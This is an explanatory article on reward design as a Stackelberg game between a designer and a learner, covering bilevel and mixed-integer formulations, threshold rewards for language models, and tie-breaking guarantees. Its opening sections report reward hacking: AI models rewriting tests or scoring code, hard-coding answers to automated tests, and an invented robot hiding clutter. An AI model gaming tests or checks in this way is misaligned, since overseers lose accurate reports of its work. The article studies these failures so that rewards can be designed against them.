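# Designing rewards against a worst-case learner: the Stackelberg formulation and its guarantees

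## How is choosing a reward a game between a designer and a learner?

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. A designer writes a reward, which is a rule that turns what happens into a number, and a training procedure then adjusts the learner until its behaviour makes that number as high as it can. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go and poker, and developers of large language models use the same method to teach them mathematics and coding. The designer never programs the behaviour itself, which results from the reward she chooses.

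The learner often responds to a reward in ways the designer did not expect. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, cite the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes language models that tried to raise their scores on programming tasks by rewriting the tests or the scoring code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, reports that some agents still hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work.

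Reward design can be modelled as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other gives its best reply. The designer commits to a reward, and the learner replies with whatever behaviour scores best under it. These games are named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which one firm fixes its output first and its rival sees that decision before choosing its own. Using this model, a designer can seek a guarantee, meaning a lower bound on what the designer gets that holds for every learner in some stated class.

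### The learner's problem

The standard model of the learner's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks later rewards. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability that the learner takes each action in each state. Its expected return $J_r(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of rewards the learner collects on average by following it.

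Returns have a useful structure. Write $m_\pi(s,a)$ for the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. This list of numbers is the policy's occupancy measure, and the return is a weighted sum of its entries:

$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,m_\pi(s,a).$$

The policy determines the visit counts and the reward only weights them, so two parties can score the same behaviour differently. For the same reason, a learner that tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies earns the average of their returns, which is never more than the better policy earns alone.

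The true objective is what the designer wants. Most authors write it as a second reward function, which gives every policy a second score, $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$. A proxy reward stands in for the true objective and can differ from it. An exploit is a policy that scores well under the reward and badly under the true objective.

*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a classroom tool, uses a grid world with pits and sets the reward for ending in a pit to +20. Any value above about 7.77 makes walking into the nearest pit the optimal policy, and the learning algorithm found that policy in all ten runs. Below that threshold, a learner that keeps falling into pits has learned badly. The two cases look alike to someone watching the grid, but only the first is an exploit, because the reward favours that policy.

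### Reward design as a two-level problem

Let $\Pi$ be the policy set, meaning all the policies the learner could adopt, and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of rewards the designer could implement. She solves

$$\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\; J_{\text{true}}(\pi_r)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi_r\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} J_r(\pi).$$

The right-hand part is the learner's best response, and the true objective appears nowhere in it. (A later section takes up how to solve such problems.)

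If the designer could write down her true objective as a reward, and the learner always found the best policy, she would simply set $r$ equal to that objective, and both would maximise the same thing. Research on reward design grew out of the ways these conditions fail.

In the earliest version, a budget limits the designer. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, considered an interested party, such as a teacher who gives out gold stars, who wants to change the behavior of someone with their own preferences. The teacher can attach extra rewards to states, but none may be negative and their expected total must stay under a cap. The student then follows the policy that is best under their original preferences plus the extra rewards.

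Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where the designer builds the agent and can give it any goal. The difficulty was the agent's own limits. In one experiment, a simulated bird hunted worms that it could see only when standing on them, and it had no memory of where it had already looked. When rewarded only for eating worms, which was the designer's true objective, it ate about 0.000009 worms per step, far fewer than a bird moving at random. A reward that mostly favored actions the bird had not tried recently raised this to 0.07, compared with 0.12 for an agent without those limits. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a designer could simply give an unbounded agent the true objective.

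Both papers assume that the designer has a formula for what she wants, which is the least safe assumption when training AI systems. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers check that the reward works in the training scenarios they think of, but the agent then meets new ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) goes further, holding that human preferences are too complex to codify at all, so every agent ends up optimising a proxy.

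### Three policies and two rewards

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which could lead it to hide things under tables. Some invented numbers show how the two-level problem applies to such a case.

A robot has three policies for tidying a room with ten stray items. The honest policy puts eight items in their proper places in forty minutes and leaves two lying about. The careless policy puts five away in ten minutes and leaves the rest. The exploit pushes all ten under the sofa in five minutes. The true objective gives one point for each item in its proper place and subtracts one for each hidden item.

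The designer is choosing between two rewards. Reward A gives one point for every item that a ceiling camera no longer detects. Reward B gives one point for every item that a sensor in the cupboard registers, and subtracts 0.2 points per minute of work.

| Policy | True objective | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Careless | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Exploit | −10 | 10 | −1 |

Suppose the designer considers only the honest and careless policies. Reward A then gives both policies exactly the same scores as her true objective, while reward B ranks them in the wrong order because the time charge cancels everything the honest robot earns. She picks A and expects a score of 8.

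With the sofa available, the learner's best response to A is the exploit, and the designer gets −10. Under B the best response is still the careless policy, and she gets 5. B now gets her 15 points more than A, even though B ranks her intended policies backwards and A ranks them correctly. Further testing on the honest and careless policies would not have revealed the problem, because A has no error on either.

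A designer who knew about the sofa could do better than either by dropping the time charge from reward B. The reward then gives 8, 5 and 0 points, and the robot cleans honestly. But this repair also depends on which policies the robot can use. If it can carry one mug past the sensor thirty times in forty minutes, it earns 30 points, or 22 with the time charge, while putting away only one item.

The robot never malfunctioned. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that matches the concepts of game theory with those of reinforcement learning, describes reward hacking as "the follower doing its job on a misspecified commitment". The monograph treats the match as exact, with the reward as the commitment and the optimal policy as the best response. This translation places the fault in the choice of reward, where results about incentives apply. It proves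 nothing new about reward hacking, and it holds only as far as training reaches an optimal policy.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion using the economics of contracts. In their model, the evaluation measures only some dimensions of a task's quality, and the learner has limited effort to divide among all of them. The learner puts too little effort into the unmeasured dimensions, and adding a measure for one of them doesn't fix the neglect of the others.

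### Why the order of moves matters

Garrido-Merchán uses a small game to show the value of moving first. The leader chooses Up or Down, and the follower chooses Left or Right. Up earns the leader 2 against Left and 4 against Right, while Down earns 1 against Left and 3 against Right. The follower earns 1 by choosing Left when the leader chooses Up, or Right when the leader chooses Down, and nothing otherwise. When both choose at once, the leader plays Up because it earns more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is Left, so the leader gets 2.

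Now suppose the leader announces that it will choose Up at random slightly less than half the time. The follower then does better with Right, and the leader's average payoff is almost 3.5. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that, in general, a leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those in the simultaneous game.

In reward design, the designer moves first because the reward is set before training starts to optimise against it. If she reasoned as if the moves were simultaneous, she would take the learner's behaviour as given and fit her reward to the policies she had already seen, which is how reward A won. The leader's gradient has two terms, one for the direct effect of her choice on her payoff and one for its effect through the follower's response. A simultaneous mover uses only the direct term, which is zero in reward design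 because the true objective depends on the reward only through the policy. The designer's whole gradient therefore comes from the learner's anticipated response, which simultaneous reasoning ignores.

Anticipating the learner's response can help the designer even when she knows exactly what the user wants. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these replies at 1 and 2, respectively. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the designer uses the user's true values as the reward, the neutral reply rises to 23% and the user's average value is 1.23. If she exaggerates the difference by setting the rewards to 0 and 3, the neutral reply rises to 69% and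 the average value is 1.69.

The policy can also lead and the reward model follow, as in work cited by Wang and colleagues that updates the two in turn. The guarantees discussed here concern a reward that stays fixed while the learner optimises.

### An indifferent learner

The phrase "worst case" suggests an opponent, which game theory can model with a zero-sum game. In such a game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and moving first no longer gives an advantage. A zero-sum learner would seek the lowest possible value of the true objective. The robot would push everything under the sofa regardless of the reward, so the designer's choice would make no difference.

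The learner in reward design is indifferent to the true objective, and the designer's influence depends entirely on this indifference. Under reward B, for example, the learner leaves the sofa alone because it gets no reward for the sofa.

Marklund and colleagues distinguish a hostile agent, which maximises the negative of the true reward, from an indifferent one, which maximises a reward unrelated to it. The hostile agent typically does much more damage, but a capable enough indifferent agent can still do far worse than one that acts at random. In their example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary reward would do everything in its power to reach the outcomes that score highest, which may look nothing like the present world.

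### What the designer does not know

With an indifferent learner, the worst case is the worst outcome consistent with what the designer knows. She may not know how the learner breaks ties, how skilled it is, or which policies are available to it.

Ties are easy to produce. If the sofa has room for only eight items, the honest policy and the exploit both earn 8 under reward A, and the designer gets either 8 or −8. Her payoff is called the optimistic value when the learner breaks ties in her favour and the pessimistic value when it breaks them against her. Zhang and Parkes noticed the problem in 2008 and suggested requiring the desired policy to win by a small margin.

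The learner's skill matters because a real learner may not find the best response. If a clumsy robot given reward A never discovers the space under the sofa, it may well settle on honest cleaning. A more capable robot with the same reward produces −10, so a good result with a weak learner is poor evidence about a strong one. Language models seem to behave in this way. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found exploits in every frontier model it tested, and that training models to reason by reinforcement learning substantially raised the rate of exploitation. To allow for imperfect learners, Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, replace the exact best response with a learning procedure that may not find it.

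A designer's ignorance of which policies the learner can choose is harder to model. The method in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) protects the designer against ties that the learner breaks unfavorably, errors in her picture of the learner's reward, and a learner that falls short of the optimum. It assumes a fully specified decision process, so the designer knows every possible policy, but designers of real training tasks rarely have such a specification. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 first-hand accounts, covering the work of over 100 researchers, in which learning systems surprised the experts who had built them. METR had tested its tasks on people and language-model agents to make the tasks robust to cheating, but newer models still found loopholes.

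The robot's designer can work out the worst result under each reward if she has the full table. If the row for the sofa is missing, she will get 8 for reward A even though her arithmetic is correct.

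## How is the best reward found when the learner's behaviour can be predicted?

If a designer knows every state, action and transition, and knows that the learner will find the best policy for the reward it is given, she can predict its response to any reward before choosing one. Finding the best reward is then a computational problem, which solvers can handle exactly for small decision processes. When a language model is trained with a penalty for deviating from a base model, a formula gives the model's response to any reward.

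### Turning the best response into linear conditions

The two-level problem from the previous section is awkward because one of its constraints is itself an optimisation. Wu and colleagues review a standard way to remove this inner optimisation. In their setting, the learner already has its own reward, and the designer adds bonuses to some states within a budget. The learner then maximises the sum of its original reward and the bonuses, $r$.

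The procedure starts by treating the visit counts $m(s,a)$ of the occupancy measure as the unknowns, since the return is linear in them. Not every list of numbers belongs to a policy, though. The counts must be non-negative, and the visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

$$\sum_a m(s,a)=\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}T(s\mid s',a')\,m(s',a').$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $T(s\mid s',a')$ is the probability that action $a'$ in state $s'$ leads to $s$. Any list that satisfies these equations comes from some policy. The learner's task is now to maximise a linear function under linear constraints, which is called a linear program.

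Linear programs come with a test for optimality, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. Suppose we attach a value $v(s)$ to each state and compute, for each action, the gap

$$d(s,a)=v(s)-r(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The counts are optimal exactly when some choice of values makes every gap non-negative and every product $m(s,a)\,d(s,a)$ zero. The value $v(s)$ can be read as the most the learner can earn from state $s$ onwards, and the gap as what it loses by taking action $a$ there. The products are zero when the learner never takes an action that loses it anything. These conditions are equivalent to the learner best-responding, but they contain no maximisation.

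The designer can now choose the bonuses, the counts and the values together, so as to maximise her true objective. Everything in this problem is linear except the products. A yes-or-no variable $z(s,a)$ for each state and action gets rid of those:

$$m(s,a)\le M\,z(s,a),\qquad d(s,a)\le M\,(1-z(s,a)),\qquad z(s,a)\in\{0,1\},$$

where $M$ is a large constant. If $z$ is 1, the gap has to be zero and the learner may use the action. If $z$ is 0, the action goes unused. The result is a mixed-integer linear program. General-purpose solvers handle these by searching over the yes-or-no choices and discarding whole groups of them whenever a bound shows that none can beat the best solution so far. (The solver also picks the counts, so if several policies tie it assumes the one that suits the designer. A later section drops that assumption.)

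In 2008, Zhang and Parkes wrote reward design as a mixed-integer program. Its yes-or-no variables record which action the learner takes in each state, and the program computes the learner's return, the designer's return and the expected cost of the bonuses under that policy. They report that their approach can handle problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Such a problem has about 95 trillion deterministic policies, far too many to try one at a time.

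### Why a budget makes the problem hard

Zhang and Parkes also proved that reward design under a budget is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for every case would yield fast algorithms for a large family of problems where none is known.

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows why finding the best reward is hard. The learner lands in one of several rooms at random. In each room it can do nothing, or do a job that lowers its own reward but benefits the designer. It does the job only if the bonus there makes up for the loss, so the designer has to decide which jobs to reward with a limited budget. This is the knapsack problem, in which one must choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size.

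Suppose the budget is 10 and there are three equally likely jobs, with costs of 6, 5 and 5 and values of 9, 6 and 6. The job that costs 6 offers the most value per unit of budget, but buying it leaves too little for either of the others. Buying the other two is better because their combined value is 12. Even though the designer knows exactly how the learner will respond to every offer, choosing the best combination is still hard.

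Gradual improvement doesn't work well here either. In another of Ben-Porat and colleagues' examples, a learner offered no bonus takes a path worth 8 to it and 2 to the designer. The designer's favourite path is worth 5 to her but only 6 to the learner, so getting the learner to take it would require a bonus of 2, and her budget is 1. Another path is worth 7 to the learner and 3.5 to the designer. A bonus of 1 on this path makes the learner indifferent between it and the default, and the designer gets 3.5 if the learner breaks the tie in her favour. With a bonus of 0.99 she gets 2, the same as with no bonus. A method that adjusts the bonus in small steps and checks for improvement would find no improvement until the bonus reached 1.

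Ben-Porat and colleagues found efficient approximation algorithms for two kinds of decision process. One of them, STAR, handles trees, where each state has only one parent, although the transition to a child may be random. It divides the budget into small units and works upwards from the leaves, recording the most that the designer can get from each state for each amount of budget used below it. This works because the smallest bonuses that induce a policy leave the learner exactly as well off as it was without any, so the bonus needed to change its action in one state doesn't depend on the bonuses further down the tree. If the designer may exceed her budget by a small fraction $\alpha$, STAR gets her at least the best value achievable within the original budget, in time polynomial in the number of states and $1/\alpha$.

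The other algorithm, DFAR, handles cases where several routes lead to the same state, which trees rule out. It requires a process with no randomness and a fixed number of steps, $H$. DFAR rounds all rewards to multiples of a small number $\varepsilon$. At each state it keeps the pairs of returns, one for the learner and one for the designer, that no other pair beats on both counts. Without randomness, the designer can induce a policy within budget exactly when the learner's own return from it falls short of the learner's best return by no more than the budget, so the last step only has to remove the pairs that fail this test. DFAR can exceed the budget by up to $H\varepsilon$ and fall short of the best value by up to $H\varepsilon$. On 10,000 random problems with five steps and ten actions per state, its average result lay between this lower bound on value and the true optimum, which the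 researchers found by brute force.

### Inducing one chosen policy

The problem is much easier for a designer who already knows which policy she wants. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, solve it with an ordinary linear program. Once the target policy is fixed, the requirement that it be optimal can be written as linear inequalities in the reward. There is one for each state and alternative action, and it ensures that switching to that action doesn't leave the learner better off. The program finds the smallest bonuses that satisfy all the inequalities. It needs no yes-or-no variables because the policy is already fixed. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, also treat the case where the designer doesn't know the learner's own reward and has to infer it from how the learner reacts to incentives.

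The hard part is choosing which policy to aim for when a budget makes some policies unattainable. If the designer could attach any reward to any action, she could simply compute the best policy for her true objective, then give the same positive reward to every action that matches it and none to the rest. Zhang and Parkes point out that this reward makes the chosen policy strictly better than all others.

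A company that trains an AI system has no budget of this kind, because the reward is only a number. It is usually limited by what it can detect. The robot's designer in the previous section wanted to reward only tidying, but she had to rely on what a ceiling camera and a cupboard sensor could detect. The complexity results apply to training only where the available rewards have a structure similar to a budget, and the simple fix applies only where someone can recognise the right action in every state.

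### A learner whose response has a formula

A language model has too many possible outputs to list in a table, but the usual alignment objective makes its best response easy to write down. Wang and colleagues build their method on this.

For a given prompt, the base model assigns each response $y$ a probability $\rho_{\text{base}}(y)$. Alignment looks for a new distribution $\rho$ that maximises

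$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\text{base}}).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\rho(y)/\rho_{\text{base}}(y))$ over responses drawn from $\rho$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets the price of separating. The best response is

$$\rho_r(y)=\frac{\rho_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_r},$$

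where $Z_r$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response starts from its base probability, which the formula multiplies by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. Some algebra turns the learner's objective into

$$\beta\log Z_r-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_r).$$

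The learner's choice $\rho$ appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the learner's only best response is $\rho_r$.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

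With a response like this, a small change in the reward produces a small change in behaviour, so the designer can improve her reward by following a gradient. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) uses this method for a learner with a related objective, which adds a bonus for randomness. However, *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that when a designer pays several learners at once, her payoff is generally not concave, so following the gradient may lead to a reward that is only locally best. Wang and colleagues don't need to follow a gradient because they can describe the form of the best reward.

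### Why the truthful reward is not the best one

The formula can be applied to the political example from the previous section, where the left-leaning answer has a base probability of 0.9 and a utility of 1, the neutral answer has a base probability of 0.1 and a utility of 2, and $\beta$ is 1. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the learner's behaviour, because $Z_r$ cancels it, so only the difference between the rewards matters.

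If the rewards equal the true utilities, they differ by 1. This multiplies the odds of the neutral answer by $e$, or about 2.7. Those odds start at one to nine, so the neutral answer's probability rises to only 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 multiply the odds by $e^3$, or about 20, which raises the probability to 69%. The table also gives the KL divergence in each case, which follows from the same formula.

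| Rewards for left-leaning and neutral | Chance of neutral answer | User's average utility | KL divergence | Utility minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (base model) | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 and 2 (truthful) | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The learner maximises reward minus the penalty, while the designer in this setup cares only about utility. If she sets the reward equal to the true utility, the learner gives up some utility to stay near the base model, which does not benefit her. She can offset the penalty by making the reward exaggerate differences in utility.

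The last column shows what happens if the designer also cares about closeness to the base model, at the same rate as the learner. The truthful reward is then the best commitment, and the exaggerated one leaves her worse off than not training. Whether she should exaggerate therefore depends on the purpose of the penalty. If it only keeps the model's writing fluent, and fluency survives a larger shift, she is right to compensate for it. If she uses it because she distrusts her utility estimates far from the base model, exaggeration removes some of her protection. With two responses, tripling the difference in rewards has the same effect as cutting $\beta$ to a third.

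Wang and colleagues deal with this by requiring every reward to lie between 0 and a cap $B$. The cap limits how far the reward can move the learner. (What closeness to the base model guarantees is the subject of a later section.)

### The threshold theorem

Let $u(y)$ be the user's utility for response $y$. Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward under the cap takes only two values, apart from responses that fall exactly on the cutoff:

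$$r^*(y)=\begin{cases}B & \text{if } u(y)>m^*\\ 0 & \text{if } u(y)<m^*\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\qquad m^*=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho_{r^*}}[u(y)].$$

Each prompt has its own cutoff $m^*$, equal to the average utility the learner delivers when it optimises against this same reward.

The reason is in the derivative of the user's average utility with respect to the reward for a single response:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_r}[u]}{\partial r(y)}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\rho_r(y)\,\bigl(u(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_r}[u]\bigr).$$

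Raising the reward for one response draws probability away from all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. This helps if the response is better than the current average and hurts if it is worse. At the optimum, every response above the average earns the maximum reward $B$ and every response below it earns nothing. The average shifts as the rewards change, so the cutoff must equal the average it produces.

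In the political example with a cap of 3, the theorem gives rewards of 0 and 3 and a cutoff of 1.69, which lies between the two utilities. The truthful reward never exceeds 2, and even with that cap, rewards of 0 and 2 would bring the user's average to 1.45 instead of 1.23.

Rewarding several good responses can work better than rewarding only the best one, even though this example might suggest otherwise. Wang and colleagues give a case with five responses and a reward cap of 2. Rewarding only the user's favourite response yields an average utility of 1.06, while a smoothed version of the threshold reward yields 1.39. The base model hardly ever produces the favourite, so it stays rare even after the reward multiplies its odds by about seven. Other good responses are already common, so making them more likely too raises average utility further.

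To find the cutoff, Wang and colleagues define a helper function:

$$F(m)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho_{\text{base}}}\bigl[w_m(y)\,(u(y)-m)\bigr],$$

where the weight $w_m(y)$ is $e^{B/\beta}$ for responses with utility of at least $m$ and 1 for the rest. This function is positive if the learner would deliver more than $m$ under a cutoff of $m$, and negative if it would deliver less. It always falls as $m$ rises and crosses zero once, at $m^*$.

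Bisection finds the crossing by repeatedly halving an interval. In the two-response example with a cap of 3, the search starts between 1 and 2. At 1.5 the function is about 0.55, so the cutoff must be higher. At 1.75 it is about −0.17, so the cutoff must be lower, and at 1.625 it is about 0.19. The interval narrows towards 1.69. A real language model has too many possible responses to average over, so the algorithm samples responses from the base model, scores each one and uses the sample average in place of $F$.

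### Tests on language models

Wang and colleagues tested the idea with two existing methods for inference-time alignment, which steers a fixed model while it generates text instead of retraining it. Controlled decoding trains a small network to predict the reward that a partly written response will eventually receive. ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, applies the reward model directly to each candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Both methods combine the resulting score with the probability the base model assigns to the token.

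The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct as base models, with prompts from HH-RLHF and SHP, two public datasets of human preferences. Publicly available reward models represented the user's utility. The comparison included the unshaped reward and two simple rescalings. "Minmax" rescales the rewards so that the lowest in a sample becomes 0 and the highest becomes a chosen bound $B$, and "meanstd" subtracts the sample mean and divides by the standard deviation.

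| Setting | Base model | Unshaped reward | Better of the two rescalings | Threshold reward | Win-tie rate against unshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
| SHP, Qwen, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.15 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| SHP, Qwen, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 3.37 | 64.0% |
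| HH-RLHF, Llama, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
| SHP, Llama, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

The middle columns give the average score from the reward model over 1,000 test prompts. The threshold reward had the highest average in all six settings, usually by a modest margin. Wang and colleagues left out controlled decoding with Llama because it did not improve on the base model even with the unshaped reward.

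For the last column, GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to 300 prompts, in random order, and scored each answer from 1 to 10. The win-tie rate is the share of prompts on which the threshold reward's answer did at least as well as the other. Across the six settings it averaged 66.8% against the unshaped reward, 69.6% against minmax and 66.7% against meanstd. These figures are weaker evidence for the threshold reward than they look, because ties count in its favour. Two equally good methods that tied on a third of the prompts would each have a win-tie rate of 67%.

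The experiments also depart from the theorem in three ways. The reward rises along a smooth curve instead of jumping at the cutoff, because a jump makes the method too sensitive to small differences in score. Wang and colleagues prove that such a curve, at a suitable steepness, does at least as well as the truthful reward. For numerical stability, they limit the weight $e^{B/\beta}$ to 2 when they compute the cutoff, which puts the cutoff closer to the base model's average than the theorem would. The decoder picks the highest-scoring token at each step, whereas the formula describes a learner that samples. The experiments therefore support rewarding above-average responses more sharply, but they don't test the exact optimum.

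The choice of cutoff seems to matter. On SHP prompts with Qwen, replacing it with the plain average of the sampled scores lowered the result from 3.40 to 3.30 with ARGS and from 3.37 to 3.18 with controlled decoding.

### If the utility model or the predicted response is wrong

The theorem takes the utility $u$ as given. In the main results, the same reward model supplies the utility and scores the outcome, so a higher score may not mean a better answer. The threshold reward could make the reward model's errors worse, because a bad response scored just above the cutoff receives the full $B$, just as an excellent one does.

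Wang and colleagues saw this kind of failure with unshaped rewards. As they increased the weight on the reward in ARGS, the reward model's scores kept rising, but its win-tie rate against the unaligned base model, as judged by GPT-4, fell below 40%. Tight caps on the reward for each token prevented the decline but led to lower scores from the reward model.

They also steered with one reward model and scored the results with another. The threshold reward still beat the alternatives, but the size of its advantage depended on which two models were used. With UltraRM and a Llama-based reward model called Skywork-Llama, the score rose from −0.97 with the unshaped reward to −0.66. With UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen, it rose only from −4.58 to −4.52. UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen disagreed on 40% of pairs of responses and picked the same favourite out of ten only about 20% of the time. If two models trained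 on human preferences can differ this much, at least one of them is a poor guide to what any particular user wants. In a separate test, random noise in the reward did little harm. This doesn't show that the method can withstand exploits, because random errors tend to average out over many responses, while an exploit is a consistent error that the learner can seek out.

The other assumption is that the designer knows how the learner responds to a reward. The formula describes a learner that can adopt any distribution over responses. A real network can represent only some of them, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the best of these is the one closest to the formula's distribution in KL divergence. How close it is depends on the network.

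Training may also stop long before it gets there. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that learning is slow whenever the reward varies little across the responses a model currently produces, however accurate the reward is. A language model can therefore learn more slowly from a more accurate reward model, and a reward model that works well for one language model can work badly for another. Wang and colleagues also find that the most truthful reward isn't the best, but their argument is about where training ends up rather than how quickly it progresses.

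When no formula fits, a designer can still simulate the learner. Gerstgrasser and colleagues build the learner's whole training procedure into a larger reinforcement learning problem, in which the designer is trained. They prove that if an optimal solution to the larger problem treats the same situation the same way each time, it is also an optimal commitment against that procedure. The proof doesn't ensure that training will find this solution, and it doesn't cover a learner whose training procedure differs from the simulated one.

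## What if several policies are equally good for the learner, or it misses the optimum?

The mixed-integer program in the previous section assumes that the learner breaks ties in the designer's favour. Training may instead end at another equally good policy, or stop slightly short of the optimum. In either case, the designer can lose her whole payoff, even if she has worked out the learner's incentives correctly.

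### Optimistic and pessimistic value

The optimistic value of a reward $r$ assumes favourable ties, and the pessimistic value assumes unfavourable ones. With $\mathrm{BR}(r)$ for the set of best responses to $r$, they are

$$\mathrm{Opt}(r)=\max_{\pi\in \mathrm{BR}(r)}J_{\text{true}}(\pi),\qquad \mathrm{Pess}(r)=\min_{\pi\in \mathrm{BR}(r)}J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader makes the commitment with the highest optimistic value, and the follower breaks ties in her favour. In a weak one, she makes the commitment with the highest pessimistic value, and the follower breaks ties against her. A designer who wants a guarantee would choose the weak version, but most research uses the strong one. The main reason, according to Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, is that a weak equilibrium may not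 exist.

Garrido-Merchán's small game from the first section shows how this happens. As long as the leader plays Up with a probability $p$ below one half, the follower answers Right and she gets $3+p$, so she wants $p$ as close to one half as possible. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, and if it then picks Left, she gets 1.5. She can therefore secure payoffs as close to 3.5 as she likes, such as 3.499, but not 3.5 itself, so 3.5 is a supremum she cannot reach. If the follower instead breaks ties in her favour, she can play one half and get 3.5.

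Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, proves that when the players also care about risk, an optimistic equilibrium still always exists but a pessimistic one may not. To guarantee that a pessimistic optimum exists, Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, require every best response to a commitment to have close counterparts among the best responses to all nearby commitments. The small game violates this condition, because Left is a best response at one half but not just below it. Pujara and Sinha also note that the pessimistic problem is harder to compute, because finding the worst of the learner's tied best responses effectively adds a third level of optimisation.

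Von Stengel and Zamir proved that in almost all games the highest optimistic value equals the pessimistic supremum, so the leader can step back slightly from a tie and lose almost nothing. Researchers have long used this result to justify the optimistic assumption. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) shows that it doesn't make the optimal commitment itself safe. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random, then with probability one the leader's best commitment is either a single action with no harmful tie or a random mixture with a harmful tie. In the small game, the harmful tie at one half lowers the leader's payoff by 2. She has to step back from the optimum, and von Stengel and Zamir's theorem doesn't specify how far.

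Reward design produces ties for a similar reason. A designer who offers the smallest bonus that works leaves the learner indifferent between policies.

### When a budget prevents the small adjustment

Wu and colleagues give an example in which stepping back is impossible. A learner crosses a small grid and can finish at one of two goals, worth 3 and 2. The designer may place a bonus of up to 1 on a square on the way to the goal worth 2. She earns 1 if the learner passes through that square and nothing otherwise.

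With the full bonus, both routes pay the learner 3. If the learner breaks the tie in her favour, she gets 1, and otherwise she gets 0. Any smaller bonus sends the learner to the goal worth 3, and she gets 0 for certain. The best optimistic value is therefore 1 and the best pessimistic value is 0. She would need to offer slightly more than 1 to break the tie herself, and her budget doesn't allow it.

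Guo and colleagues found a similar obstacle in security games, in which a defender schedules patrols and an attacker then picks a target. In their example, the defender has one patrol, which must follow one of four fixed schedules. The optimistic solution gives her −1/3 if an indifferent attacker picks the target that hurts her least. No nearby plan makes the attacker strictly prefer that target, and the most she can guarantee with a nearby plan is close to −2/3. A quite different plan gets her arbitrarily close to −1/2. Assuming favourable ties therefore makes her overestimate her payoff and choose the wrong plan.

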